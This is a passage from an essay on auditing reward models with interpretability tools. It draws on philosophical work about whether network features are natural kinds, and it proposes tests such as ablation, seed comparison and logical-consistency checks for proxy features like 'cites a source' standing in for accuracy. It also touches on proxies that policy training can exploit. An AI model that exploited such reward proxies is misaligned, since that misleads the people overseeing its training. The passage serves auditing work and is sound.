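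Ilyas and colleagues showed that real networks rely on features like this. They changed photographs too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a trained network give a particular wrong answer. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong answer and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. Yet the new network classified ordinary photographs much better than chance, so the invisible changes must have contained patterns that also go with those labels in ordinary photographs.

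These patterns meet one standard for natural kinds because they project to new photographs. Whether they meet Boyd's standard depends on what keeps them together. The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether such features are artefacts or real patterns that people have failed to notice. Lens flare is an example of an artefact. It is good evidence of where the sun is, but the camera produces it, so it will mislead anyone who switches cameras. A fine texture in an animal's fur that people can't see would be a real pattern. Freiesleben reports that Buckner thinks predictive concepts unknown to people could help us understand what natural kinds are in a new way.

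The same question arises for an unfamiliar feature in a reward model. The feature might track the habits of the language models that wrote the preferred answers. If so, it should stop predicting people's choices when the answers come from other sources. To test this, an auditor can have new raters compare answers on the same topics written by other language models and by people. If the feature still predicts choices, it is less likely to be an artefact of how the developer collected the data, though it could still be a natural shortcut, such as length.

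Florian Boge offers a third way to describe what networks learn. As Freiesleben explains, Boge (2023) argues that networks develop "functional concept proxies", which can stand in for a concept in certain inferences without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. Boge also thinks some of these proxies may represent important scientific concepts that people don't have yet.

A reward model could use "cites a source" as a proxy for accuracy, since citing a source might predict the right choice almost every time in the preference data. An auditor can detect this by testing whether the feature obeys logical constraints on accuracy. Two answers that contradict each other can't both be accurate, so a feature for accuracy shouldn't be fully active on both. If the feature is fully active on both "Yes, according to a 2019 study" and "No, according to a 2019 study" as answers to the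 same question, it is responding to the citation.

Boge's account fits language models better than either extreme. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. A feature may also behave like a human concept in most inferences but not in a few, so how well it matches the concept is a matter of degree that the auditor has to measure for each feature.

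### What an auditor can assume

Many of an auditor's conclusions don't require features to be natural kinds. To show that a reward model penalises web addresses in a set of answers, the auditor only needs to remove the addresses and measure the change in score. The result doesn't depend on whether the dictionary has one latent for web addresses or five, or whether another seed would give different latents. The table shows what other conclusions require.

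| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This property changes the scores of the tested answers | A causal effect in those answers |
| Removing this direction will correct similar answers | A causal effect, and a check for side effects on answers like them |
| The score will respond in the same way on new topics | A category that projects to those topics |
| Answers in this category share other properties | A cluster of properties, with a reason for it to persist |
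| Another reward model will have the same feature | Convergence, or a shared base model or dataset |
| The reward model has no other important features | A complete inventory, which no current method provides |

An auditor should be especially careful with counts of latents, which depend on how finely a dictionary divides each category. Suppose one dictionary has ten latents for natural categories and two for unnatural ones, so about 17% are unnatural. A larger dictionary might split each of the ten into five and leave the other two unsplit. The share of unnatural latents would fall to about 4%, although the reward model hadn't changed. The auditor could instead remove all the latents in a suspect category and measure how much the scores of a fixed set of answers change. This measure is better because it depends less on how the dictionary divides the category.

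An auditor should describe an unnatural category by the answers whose scores it changes and treat the latent as a clue. If the category has been found in only one dictionary, training two or three more with different seeds and sizes will show whether it recurs. Training an autoencoder on a randomised copy of the reward model will show how many equally convincing latents appear when there are no learned features to find.

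An auditor who has to predict scores for untested answers will find it hard to avoid assuming that features are natural kinds. Training a language model against the reward will produce such answers, and a penalty on web addresses that worked well in the preference data may behave differently on them. The auditor can rely less on this assumption by sampling answers at intervals during training, repeating the edits on them, and asking people to judge the results.
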